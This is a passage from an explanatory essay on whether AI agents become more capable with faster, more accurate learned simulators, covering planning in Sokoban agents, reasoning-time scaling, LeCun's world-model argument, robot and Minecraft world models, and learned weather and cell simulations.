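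The agent learned from rewards alone and has no separate world model. Its network updates its internal state three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could predict from this state which way the agent would later push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a blocked route and found another.

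Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these plans by changing them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short route or a long one. They then edited the network's last layer, adding the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route and a pattern pointing along the long one. The agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% with random patterns. A similar change to the planned path of a box worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% with random patterns.

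The plans also improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, and the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the point in training when these plans appeared. This evidence shows that an agent trained without a model uses its predictions to choose actions, which the theorem by Richens and colleagues couldn't show. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later examined a similar network and identified the connections that extend a path from one square to the next, which they compare to a model of how the game changes.

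But this network's layout matches the Sokoban grid square by square, which makes planning in Sokoban easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a small Pac-Man game and in another type of network. They say it is still unknown whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Reasoning before answering

Since 2024, many language models have written out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model may try several approaches, check a result and start again, so the reasoning can work as a search even though no programmer wrote a search procedure.

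In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tested its R1-Zero model on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students. Training with rewards for correct answers raised the model's first-attempt score from 15.6% to 71.0%. That gain came from both learning and extra computing, because the model also learned to reason at greater length. Taking the most common of 64 answers from the same trained model raised the score to 86.7%, a gain of nearly 16 percentage points using about 64 times as much computing.

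In the same month, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues changed only how long a model reasoned. Whenever the model was about to stop, they added "Wait" so that it would continue. Its AIME score rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two of the exam's 30 problems.

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, more reasoning effort greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's performance when the harness kept only its notes, but hardly improved it when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning. With only its notes, the model probably used some of the extra computation to work out the same things again.

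Extra reasoning can also worsen performance, as extra simulations did for MuZero. In 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found that on some tasks, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details, models became less accurate the longer they reasoned.

Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) compared giving a language model more computing at run time with giving it more training. On problems that a small model sometimes got right, more computing at run time let it outperform a model 14 times larger when both used the same total computing. On the hardest problems, more training worked better. Searching among a model's answers doesn't help much if the model almost never produces a good one.

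### Running the program instead of predicting it

A programmer can find out what a few lines of code will do by tracing them in her head or by running them. In 2024, Alex Gu and colleagues used 800 short Python functions to test how well language models can predict what code will output without running it. GPT-4 was correct 81% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Newer models do better, but a computer can run functions like these in a fraction of a second and get the right answer.

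A coding agent edits a program, runs its tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It gets results quickly and can undo its mistakes, so it doesn't need a fast model for this step.

Running code also makes search more useful. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues had a language model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and when it made 250 attempts per bug, at least one was correct for 56% of them. Fixing that many requires a way to identify the correct attempt, which the tests provided here. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, where the most common answer was chosen, results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

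In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used a similar method to find a way of multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Language models proposed changes to programs, a computer ran and scored each version, and the models then proposed changes to the best ones. AlphaEvolve needed language models that had learned to make promising changes, but it didn't have to predict how well a program would score because it ran each one.

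Tests find only the mistakes they check for, and some programs are too dangerous to try out directly. An agent that writes software for a hospital ventilator should test it on a simulated patient, not a real one, and that test is only as reliable as the simulation.

### What each can replace, and at what cost

Learning can replace much of the search that an agent would otherwise do when it acts, but someone has to pay for the training first. Jones's exchange rate shows when this is worthwhile. If C is the cost of training, S is the cost of searching for each move, and n is the number of moves the program will ever make, then ten times as much training costs an extra 9C and saves 14/15 of nS. It pays if

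n > 9.6 × C/S.

For example, if training costs $1,000 and searching costs one cent per move, the extra training saves money only if the program will make more than about 960,000 moves. The figures will differ for other games and networks, but the same reasoning applies: learning is cheaper than search only for situations that come up often.

A general agent will meet many situations only once, so it has more reason to search than a chess program does. But search can't fully replace learning. Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban agents searched with a perfect model and still chose badly. An agent also has to learn which actions to consider and which outcomes are good, because otherwise the number of possibilities it must search grows too quickly for faster computers to keep up.

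Prediction in the broad sense is harder to do without, since a value function predicts future reward. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network to name Stockfish's best move directly, without estimating the chance of winning. It solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, while a network of the same size that predicted the chance of winning after each move solved 83.3%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of training data, because each position provides one best move but about 30 winning chances, one for each legal move.

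Simulation is easier to replace because practice, a value function or a quick test in the real environment can each take its place, often using fewer resources. Simulation is hardest to replace when a situation is new, a real trial would be slow or dangerous, and the agent can already tell a good outcome from a bad one.

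## Do agents become more capable as their learned simulators get faster and more accurate?

A robot clearing the table in a stranger's kitchen has never practised there, and it can't build every possible stack of glasses to find out which will topple. Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025, argues that such a robot needs a learned world model and that a language model is no substitute. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to pursue the idea, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

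### LeCun's argument

LeCun said in a February 2026 speech that agents "cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions" (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). He said language models can't do this and that he sees no alternative to world models.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun explains that an agent with a world model can plan how to reach a goal even in a situation it has never encountered. A pure language model, he says, writes one token after another and never compares alternatives. Its developers have to train it for the questions it will face, and there are always more unusual questions than they can cover.

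LeCun also thinks a world model should leave out details it can't predict. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite, but no such list exists for the next frame of a video. Someone watching a street can predict that the bus will pull away, but not how each leaf on the trees will flutter, and a model that predicts every pixel has to guess about the leaves too. LeCun compares leaving out such details to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure from its volume, temperature and quantity while ignoring the positions of individual molecules.

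His design, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), has two parts that learn together. An encoder turns an image into a set of numbers, and a predictor estimates the numbers for a later or hidden part of the scene. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same numbers, so the training method has to prevent this.

This is a form of coarse-graining, and LeCun expects it to reduce the computation that predictions need and let them reach further into the future. He imagines a hierarchy whose lower levels make detailed short-term predictions and whose higher levels make vaguer long-term ones. He claims that world models are necessary for *human-level* intelligence, but he doesn't claim that this hierarchy would make a machine general. He thinks people aren't general either, since a $30 gadget can beat most of them at chess.

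### The reply from text-trained agents

Text contains a lot of information about the consequences of actions. A recipe may warn that a sauce will split if it boils, so a model trained to predict the next word of recipes may also learn something about heat. Zhu notes that the same training can teach a model to predict actions, their results, or the action that led from one situation to another. According to Quanta Magazine, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever are among the researchers who think large language models contain something like Craik's small-scale model.

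The agents' results are also evidence against LeCun's view. GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, which AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes as requiring agents to model unfamiliar environments and plan in them. LeCun can answer that Astra isn't a pure language model. He says that a system that generates many candidates and picks the best is doing a primitive form of search, and that it should search in an abstract representation instead of in words. His claim about pure language models could then still be true, but it would apply to few of today's leading agents.

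LeCun concedes that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports the reasoning. He points out that in code and mathematics a system can rate its own attempts, because a computer can run the program or check the proof. He told Wired that code generation would be useful in many areas but would not lead to human-level intelligence, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. By June 2026 he was calling better language models "kind of a slow way" forward, Observer reports. If they are only slow, world models of his kind are a better route to human-level intelligence but not a necessary one.

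LeCun also compares the amount of data that children and chatbots learn from. The public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which he says is roughly what a child sees in four years. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he concludes that a child learns more from watching the world than a chatbot learns from all that text. But raw bytes are a poor measure of information, because each moment of vision mostly repeats the one before. Children born blind also develop ordinary general intelligence, though LeCun could reply that they learn about the physical world by touch.

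His best evidence is that no robot can yet do what a cat does. But robots may lack better hands or more practice as well as a world model. On the other side, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that making language models larger will soon stop working.

### Mitchell's doubt

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees with LeCun that internal models matter. She wrote in *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (2023) that AI systems seemed to lack the rich mental models that people use to imagine the results of their actions. Her essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes such models as compressed, simulatable and causal. But she doubts that an internal model of physical reality will make a machine generally intelligent.

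In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), Mitchell says that "world model" has become a name for whatever current AI lacks. Researchers haven't settled what such a model should represent, and nobody knows whether representing physical reality would produce intelligence that generalises. She also thinks that AI systems need to estimate how uncertain their own predictions are, which LeCun wants too. The article is a Chinese adaptation of *Could a new approach to AI finally deliver artificial general intelligence?* The original is probably by Daniel Cossins in New Scientist, because MIT News cites his interview for a remark by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum that also appears in the Chinese version.

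Tenenbaum adds that people have many models and switch between them depending on the task. A tenant negotiating her rent needs a model of her landlord, and a model of how glasses fall won't help her. To answer Mitchell, researchers would have to improve an agent's model of the physical world and see whether the agent also got better at tasks like negotiating. So far they have mostly measured how learned simulators help with the kinds of task those simulators model.

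### Choosing a robot's next movement

An agent can use a learned simulator to compare actions just before taking them. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta presented in 2025 with LeCun as a coauthor, does this for robot arms. The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the encoder's representation of the hidden parts. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a model to predict how the representation changes when the arm makes a given movement.

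The robot's goal is a photograph, such as one of a cup in the right place. The planner tries 800 possible movements in the model, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the code for the photograph, and tries 800 more like them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the best movement found, and the planner starts again from a new camera image.

In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, a robot controlled by V-JEPA 2-AC moved a cup to its target in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot movements and doesn't plan, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. The researchers helped V-JEPA 2-AC by supplying pictures of the intermediate stages of these tasks and by trying different camera positions until they found one that worked well.

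In one of the laboratories, they also compared it with Cosmos, the video-generating model, with ten trials per task:

| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 800 | 80 |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Move a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Move a box | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC made 8,000 predictions in 16 seconds, or one every 2 milliseconds. Cosmos made 800 in 4 minutes, or one every 300 milliseconds, which is 150 times slower. If each prediction covers a quarter of a second of movement (the interval between frames in V-JEPA 2-AC's robot training), the models simulated movement at 125 times and about 0.8 times real speed, counting the predictions for all candidate actions. Even so, the robot with the faster model spent 16 seconds planning each quarter-second of movement,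 which is too slow to catch a falling glass.

Because the cup didn't move, speed could help only by letting the planner compare more candidates. It's unclear how much that helped, because the models also differ in other ways, including their size and how they measure the distance to the goal. A fairer test would limit V-JEPA 2-AC to 80 candidates, or give Cosmos the 40 minutes per action it would need for 800. If the gap remained, speed wouldn't be the cause. Both models succeeded only 20% of the time at grasping the box, which already suggests that speed has limits.

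### Practising inside the model

An agent can also use a simulator to train before it has to act. In 2023 Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced DreamerV3, which learns a world model from its own experience and trains a policy on experience simulated by that model. It simulates about 15 steps at a time and uses a value function to estimate the rewards after that. When it acts, it follows the policy without simulating ahead. It did well on more than 150 tasks using the same settings for all of them, though it learned each one separately.

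One of these tasks was to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, where the player has to collect wood, make tools and dig for ore in a new landscape each time. DreamerV3 learned to do this without human examples within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps per second. Fifteen imagined steps would cover only three-quarters of a second, far less than it takes to find a diamond, so DreamerV3 had to rely mostly on its value function to predict long-term rewards.

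Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in September 2025, learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, without practising in the real game. It first built a world model and imitated the players, then practised inside the model. In the real game, it used the screen image to control the mouse and keyboard. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of its hour-long attempts, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and got a diamond in 0.7%. Even this low diamond rate is impressive, because finding one takes more than 20,000 actions. Dreamer 4 also did better than a version that only imitated people.

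Dreamer 4 generates 21 frames per second on a single processor, and the game runs at 20, so the model is only about 1.05 times as fast as real time. That is enough because the policy acts without waiting for a simulation. A faster model would make training shorter or less expensive, but the agent would end up equally skilled if it practised the same amount with equally accurate predictions.

The model's errors matter more than its speed. Its input covers only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and it often gets the contents of the player's inventory wrong. If it let the agent make a pickaxe without enough iron, the agent would learn a plan that fails in the real game, and a faster model would only let the agent practise that mistake more often.

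### Generating worlds to explore

DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 need a separate world model for each game or set of recordings they learn from, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (August 2025) can generate a new interactive world from a written description. It renders the world in high definition at 24 frames per second as a person or agent moves through it. The world stays consistent for a few minutes, and the model's visual memory goes back about one minute.

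Genie 3 takes about one second to simulate one second of a scene, so its real-time factor is about 1. Developers can give an agent more practice by running more copies. If a robot shopkeeper needs 10,000 hours of practice, one copy would take more than a year, but 1,000 copies would take ten hours. Parallel copies don't help when a robot has to predict the result of one long plan before carrying it out.

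DeepMind gave its SIMA agent goals in Genie 3 worlds, such as walking to a particular machine, and showed it pursuing them. At launch it published examples but no success rates, and walking around is much simpler than running a shop. Generated worlds also omit some information, such as smells. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* gives the example of a shop video that doesn't show that a broken freezer is spoiling the fish. An agent that practised in a generated version of that shop could learn to find the fish counter but not to recognise the smell of spoiled fish.

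In 蒋's article, Hafner points out that Dreamer 4 is an agent that contains a world model, whereas Genie 3 generates worlds for other agents to explore. To show that Genie 3 makes agents more capable, researchers would need to train two similar agents, give only one of them extra practice in generated worlds, and test both in real places.

### Realistic pictures, wrong consequences

Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and its collar vanishes. A viewer might not notice, but a robot that had to attach a lead to the collar would fail.

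In October 2025 Jiahan Zhang and colleagues published World-in-World, a test of whether generated video helps an agent act. The agent proposes several plans, a video model predicts how each would look, and the agent uses the videos to choose one. It then acts in a simulated environment, sees what actually happens and plans again. The tasks include recognising partly hidden objects, answering questions about a building, finding the place shown in a photograph, and moving objects with a robot arm.

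*Controllability*, or how closely a video follows the action it is meant to show, mattered more than visual quality, and the best-looking videos did not reliably lead to the most success. If a robot is considering a 30-degree left turn, a sharp video of a 60-degree turn will mislead it about where the door will be, while a blurry video of the 30-degree turn can still be useful. Training a video model further on recordings of actions and their results also helped more than switching to a more powerful model without that training.

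World-in-World provides some evidence that faster simulators help agents. On the recognition task, raising the average number of simulations per attempt from 3 to 11 increased one agent's success rate from about 53% to 61%. A faster model could run those extra simulations in the same time. The gains were much smaller for the robot arm, probably because the video models were poor at predicting what happens when objects touch.

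Other tests measure physical accuracy directly. For Physics-IQ (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 events, such as falling dominoes, and had video models continue each clip. A model scores 100% if its continuations match the real events as closely as a second filming would. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10%, although its videos were so realistic that an AI judge could barely tell them from real ones. The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. Later that year MAGI-1's developers reported 56%, so physical accuracy has improved quickly. But the test can't score predictors like V-JEPA 2-AC, which don't produce video, and it doesn't involve choosing actions.

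In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether video models learn general laws of motion by training them on simple simulated objects that followed known laws. The models predicted familiar kinds of motion almost perfectly, but made much larger errors at speeds and sizes outside the training range, and neither larger models nor more data fixed this. The models seemed to copy the most similar examples they had seen. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball tended to turn it into a square.

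### A map of streets that don't exist

A system trained on text can also predict well despite having a bad model of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. A model trained on shortest routes almost always chose legal turns and produced a valid route between a given start and destination.

The researchers tested whether the models had learned the map by comparing different sets of directions that lead to the same corner. What a driver can do next depends only on where she is, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after each set. The models often didn't. When the researchers drew the street map that best fitted one model's routes, it included streets that don't exist, some of which ran over others at impossible angles.

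The errors mattered when something unexpected happened. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with a different legal turn, the success rate of the model trained on shortest routes fell from about 99% to about two-thirds. A model trained on random journeys did much better, presumably because it had seen more routes between places, though its map still contained impossible streets. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* concludes more broadly that a model can predict sequences very well without learning the world that produced them.

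This result is consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which covers only agents that are competent at many goals and so doesn't apply to a model that gets lost after one detour. The result shows that testers have to change the route, instead of only checking the next turn, to find out whether a language model has learned a map, but it doesn't show that language models can't learn one.

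### Faster planning and better evidence

Since V-JEPA 2-AC, researchers have greatly reduced the computation needed to plan in abstract representations. Fast-JEPA, for example, skips the intermediate states of a plan. In March 2026 Lucas Maes, LeCun and colleagues presented LeWorldModel, which has about 15 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can learn a task on one processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than systems that rely on large pretrained networks, with broadly similar success on simulated control tasks. The extra speed lowers computing costs, but on these tasks it didn't bring a matching increase in what the agent could do.

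Other researchers make each prediction slower and more accurate. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan et al., 2026) studies agents that work in shared office software. These agents can't compare plans by trying each one, because if one plan deletes a customer's record, any later plan that needs the record will fail.

Earlier simulators predicted the result of an action from one fixed description of the system. In the new method, the simulator can read from the real system but not change it. It might read a customer's record to find her account, then the account to find which policy applies, then the policy to find an exception. It can also run a short program to compute exactly what an edited document would contain.

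Li and colleagues prove that choosing what to read one step at a time can save an enormous amount of work. If there are D steps and each leads to one of K items, the simulator needs at most D + 1 reads. A simulator that has to choose everything it will read in advance needs at least

(1 − δ − 1/β) × K^D,

where δ is the error rate it can accept and β is the length of the needed information in bits. With three steps, ten possibilities at each, a 10% error rate and 20 bits, that means 4 reads instead of 850.

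With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator, agents using this method completed 66.7% of online-shop customer service tasks with one candidate plan and 89.5% with 16. An earlier simulator called SIMIA, which relies on a single description, reached 9.7% and 19.3%. Agents therefore did far better with one well-informed simulation than with 16 poorly informed ones. Across all the tests, the new method beat SIMIA by about 40 percentage points and a simulator specially trained for the job by about 12.

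These simulators are language models, so the result counts against LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the consequences of actions. But the consequences here are changes to records that a program can read exactly. The method also requires the records to stay the same while the simulator reads them, so it is unsuitable for situations that keep changing in the meantime, such as a glass falling.

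### Speed, accuracy and control

The Dreamer 4 paper reports one of the few comparisons in which a faster simulator was less useful than a slower one. A person attempted 16 tasks, such as digging and building, inside different learned simulators of Minecraft, and could finish a task only if the simulator kept responding sensibly to the mouse and keyboard.

| Model | Frames per second | Length of play it can see | Tasks completed |
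|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 44 | 1.0 seconds | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | about 5 | 1.6 seconds | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 21 | 9.6 seconds | 14 of 16 |

The fastest model was useless for these tasks, and the slowest came second. The models differ in many ways, and a person chose the actions, so this isn't a controlled test of speed either. But the result is consistent with World-in-World's finding that success correlates best with whether a model responds correctly to actions.

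Control in this sense is accuracy about what would happen after each available action. A model can also be accurate in ways that don't help an agent choose. For example, neither a perfect weather forecast nor a perfect picture of the wallpaper helps a robot decide how to stack glasses in a kitchen.

Speed becomes valuable once a model is good enough at predicting which action is better. Extra simulations helped in World-in-World, as did extra imagined futures in the industrial robot system Cortex 2.0, because they contained useful information about which action to choose. If a model's errors always favour the same wrong action, more simulations will only make the agent more confident in its mistake. Speed is also essential when conditions change while the agent is deciding, but most of these experiments set no time limit.

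None of these studies tests generality. V-JEPA 2-AC worked in new laboratories, but only on a few simple tasks with the same type of robot arm. DreamerV3 used one learning method for over 150 tasks, but trained a separate specialist for each. Dreamer 4 trained its world model on players' key presses from only Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and the model could still predict the effects of actions fairly well in the game's other dimensions. However, the model had already seen video of those dimensions, and the test measured its predictions rather than the agent's skill.

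*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines* (2025) argues that researchers usually test what a model has already learned from large amounts of data, and rarely test how efficiently it learns a new environment by exploring. AutumnBench does test this, but it compares whole agents and doesn't vary the speed of their simulators. To find out whether faster simulation makes an agent more general, researchers would need to give one agent versions of the same simulator that differ only in speed, and test it on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, including some with deadlines and some unrelated to physics.

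## How far can physical and biological processes be outrun, and does doing so make a system general?

Learned simulators can barely run Minecraft in real time, but weather forecasters began simulating the atmosphere faster than real time decades ago. During the First World War, the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating by hand how the weather at two places in Europe would change in six hours, a real-time factor of about 0.006. He wrongly predicted a huge jump in air pressure. In 1950 a team using ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, took about 24 hours to make a 24-hour forecast, a factor of about 1. Today's programs simulate ten days in an hour or less. Living cells, though much smaller than the atmosphere, have proved much harder to simulate faster than real time.

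### Ten days of weather in under a minute

A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes. It uses the equations of physics to calculate how the air, heat and moisture in each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces HRES, for many years the leading single forecast of this kind. HRES simulates ten days in about an hour on a supercomputer, a real-time factor of 240.

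In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) replaced the equations with a neural network trained on records of past weather. The network takes in the world's weather now and six hours ago. For each time, the input has 227 numbers, such as the temperature and wind at different heights, for each of about a million points on the globe. The network predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one.

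GraphCast still simulates the weather, because it steps through the intermediate states. But it covers ten days in 40 steps, while HRES takes about 1,900 steps of seven and a half minutes each. In each step, GraphCast transfers the data to a mesh of about 41,000 points, with links between both neighbouring and distant places. It passes information along these links 16 times, then adds the change it predicts to the latest state.

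The whole forecast takes less than a minute on one specialised chip, more than 14,400 times faster than real time. Training took about four weeks on 32 such chips, using 39 years of data.

GraphCast made smaller errors than HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, above nearly all weather. GraphCast also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately from 18 hours to almost five days ahead, though HRES was better at identifying extreme heat 12 hours ahead. The comparison left out rainfall because rainfall records have known errors. HRES also works on a finer grid.

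A forecast with smaller errors isn't always more useful. Suppose a storm will cross a town in either the morning or the evening. GraphCast's training penalises squared errors, which favours a forecast of moderate wind all day, even though that matches neither outcome. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts get blurrier the further ahead they look. When they blurred both systems' forecasts to minimise the errors, GraphCast still had smaller errors in 88% of the comparisons.

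*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) dealt with the blurring by generating many separate futures. It begins each 12-hour step with random noise and refines it repeatedly into a sharp picture of the weather. Different noise produces a different future, so the storm may come in the morning in some and in the evening in others. One chip generates a 15-day future in about 8 minutes, roughly 2,700 times faster than the weather itself, and 50 chips can generate 50 futures in the same time. GenCast's probabilities were better than those of ENS, ECMWF's conventional set of 50 futures, on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

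Someone who knows the cost of acting can use these probabilities to decide whether to act. In an example from Price and colleagues, preparing relief supplies for a heatwave costs a twentieth as much as being caught unprepared, so preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 5%. For a rare heatwave the next day, decisions based on GenCast captured 1.9 times as much of the possible benefit as decisions based on ENS. GenCast supplies only the probability, so a person still has to estimate the costs and apply the rule.

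*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents a later model, FGN. It generates a 15-day forecast in just under a minute, 8 times as fast as GenCast, and is also more accurate. FGN is larger than GenCast and each of its steps covers half as much forecast time, but it needs only one pass through the network per step, while GenCast needs many. The speed didn't make FGN more accurate, since it would make the same forecasts on a chip a tenth as fast.

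### Learned forecasts in 2026

ECMWF began issuing learned forecasts alongside its conventional ones in 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its learned system, AIFS, has 5% to 15% smaller errors than its physics-based system for most variables in medium-range forecasts (up to about two weeks ahead). ECMWF says the version of AIFS that produces a set of possible forecasts is over ten times as fast as the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. In 2026 ECMWF extended AIFS to ocean waves and snow cover, and it reports that AIFS predicts waves substantially better than the physical model.

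The UK Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* describes training a model called FastNet to reduce blurring. The model is trained to keep the right amount of energy in small features as well as large ones, so that cold fronts stay sharp. In September 2026 Google introduced WeatherNext 3, which makes hourly forecasts with details as small as 5 kilometres. It reportedly predicted temperature, wind speed and humidity better than both conventional systems and other learned ones, according to dpa-AFX's *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026).

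Learned forecasters still rely on physics. A forecast has to start from an estimate of the present weather everywhere, including over oceans with few instruments. ECMWF makes this estimate, called an *analysis*, by combining recent observations with a short physics-based forecast. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that learned forecasters mostly depend on such analyses, both in training and at the start of each forecast. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system in 2026, it retrained AIFS on data from the new version, and ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that this clearly helped.

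This dependence may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, an experimental system that makes forecasts from observations without an analysis. ECMWF began running it in real time in November.

### A cell that outruns its simulation

The bacterium JCVI-syn3A is about as simple as a living cell can be. Scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute made it by removing nearly half of another bacterium's genes, leaving 493. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* has more than 4,000. JCVI-syn3A divides about every 105 minutes.

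Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has spent years simulating it. In 2022 Zane Thornburg and colleagues published a three-dimensional simulation of the first 20 minutes of its life. In 2026 they published one of the whole cycle, from a newborn cell to two daughters. It combines several methods:

- For *metabolism*, which turns food into energy and building materials, it solves equations for how the concentrations of chemicals change.
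- For *genes and proteins*, it moves individual molecules at random through a grid of boxes about ten nanometres wide. When two molecules meet, they may react.
- For the *chromosome*, it treats the DNA as a long string of beads that the cell copies and pulls apart.
- For *growth and division*, it adds material to the membrane, with the cell's changing shape based on microscope images.

The simulation matches several laboratory measurements, including how long the cell takes to divide and how long its messenger RNA lasts. But many of the simulation's reaction rates come from experiments, and nobody knows what roughly 90 of the cell's genes do.

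Simulating the 105-minute cycle took about six days of computing, so the cell is about 80 times as fast as its simulation. A biologist can therefore find out what the cell will do next much sooner by watching one. The simulation is useful for other reasons, such as showing the position of every simulated molecule at any moment, which no microscope can do in a real cell.

A simulation can keep up with a cell more easily if it leaves out detail. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes, mostly without tracking where its molecules were. The simulation took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real cell takes to divide. Following every atom of JCVI-syn3A would require time steps of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps per cell cycle. If each step took a millisecond to compute, simulating one cycle would take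 about 100 million years.

| Simulation | Time simulated | Computing time | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 10 days | about 1 hour | 240 |
| GraphCast | 10 days | under 1 minute | over 14,400 |
| GenCast | 15 days | about 8 minutes | 2,700 |
| FGN | 15 days | just under 1 minute | over 21,600 |
| *M. genitalium* (2012) | about 10 hours | about 10 hours | about 1 |
| JCVI-syn3A (2026) | 105 minutes | about 6 days | 0.01 |

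A planet's weather is easier to outrun than a bacterium because it allows much more coarse-graining. Each point on GraphCast's grid represents a square 28 kilometres across, and a forecaster can ignore almost everything that happens inside that square over a six-hour step. A bacterium has only one or two copies of most genes and often just a few copies of each messenger RNA. A chance collision between molecules can therefore change how much of a protein the cell makes, and a model that averaged over the molecules would miss this variation.

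### Predicting the result without the process

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, from 2020, predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding. It compares the protein with related ones from other species, finds parts that tend to change together, and infers which parts probably touch.

AlphaFold usually takes longer to predict a protein's shape than the protein takes to fold. John Jumper and colleagues reported that the network needed about a minute for a protein of 384 amino acids, not counting the search for related proteins, whereas many proteins fold in less than a second. AlphaFold is valuable because determining the final shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Simulating the folding would be far slower than running AlphaFold. Around 2010, Anton, a supercomputer built for this purpose, simulated roughly ten microseconds of a small protein's motion per day, a real-time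 factor of about 10⁻¹⁰.

Biologists also want to predict how a cell reacts when they switch genes on or off. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models on this task, including five that had already trained on data from many cells. One test used data from human cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the data for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs.

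The researchers compared the models with simple addition. If turning up gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units, and turning up gene B raises it by 1, this method predicts that turning up both will raise it by 3. All seven models made larger errors than addition. For single genes that the models hadn't seen, none consistently beat a simple linear formula or the average effect of the genes in the training data.

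Henry Miller and colleagues replied later in 2025 that common ways of scoring these predictions barely separate good models from uninformative ones, and that deep-learning models do better on scores designed to avoid this problem. The dispute is about accuracy, because all these models are much faster than the cells, which may take days to respond. The cell models had only 162 examples of what turning up genes does to these cells, whereas the weather model GraphCast learned from about 57,000 successive states of one atmosphere.

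### Errors that double

A weather forecaster with perfect equations would still fail eventually, because nobody can measure today's weather perfectly. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow roughly exponentially at first. If the initial error is δ₀ and the growth rate is λ, the error after time t is

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt).

Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. Setting δ(T) = Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

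T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose temperature errors double every two days, so λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is 0.1°C and the forecast becomes useless at 3.2°C, the error can double five times, so the horizon is ten days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy would allow about 3.3 more doublings, which would extend the horizon by about 6.6 days.

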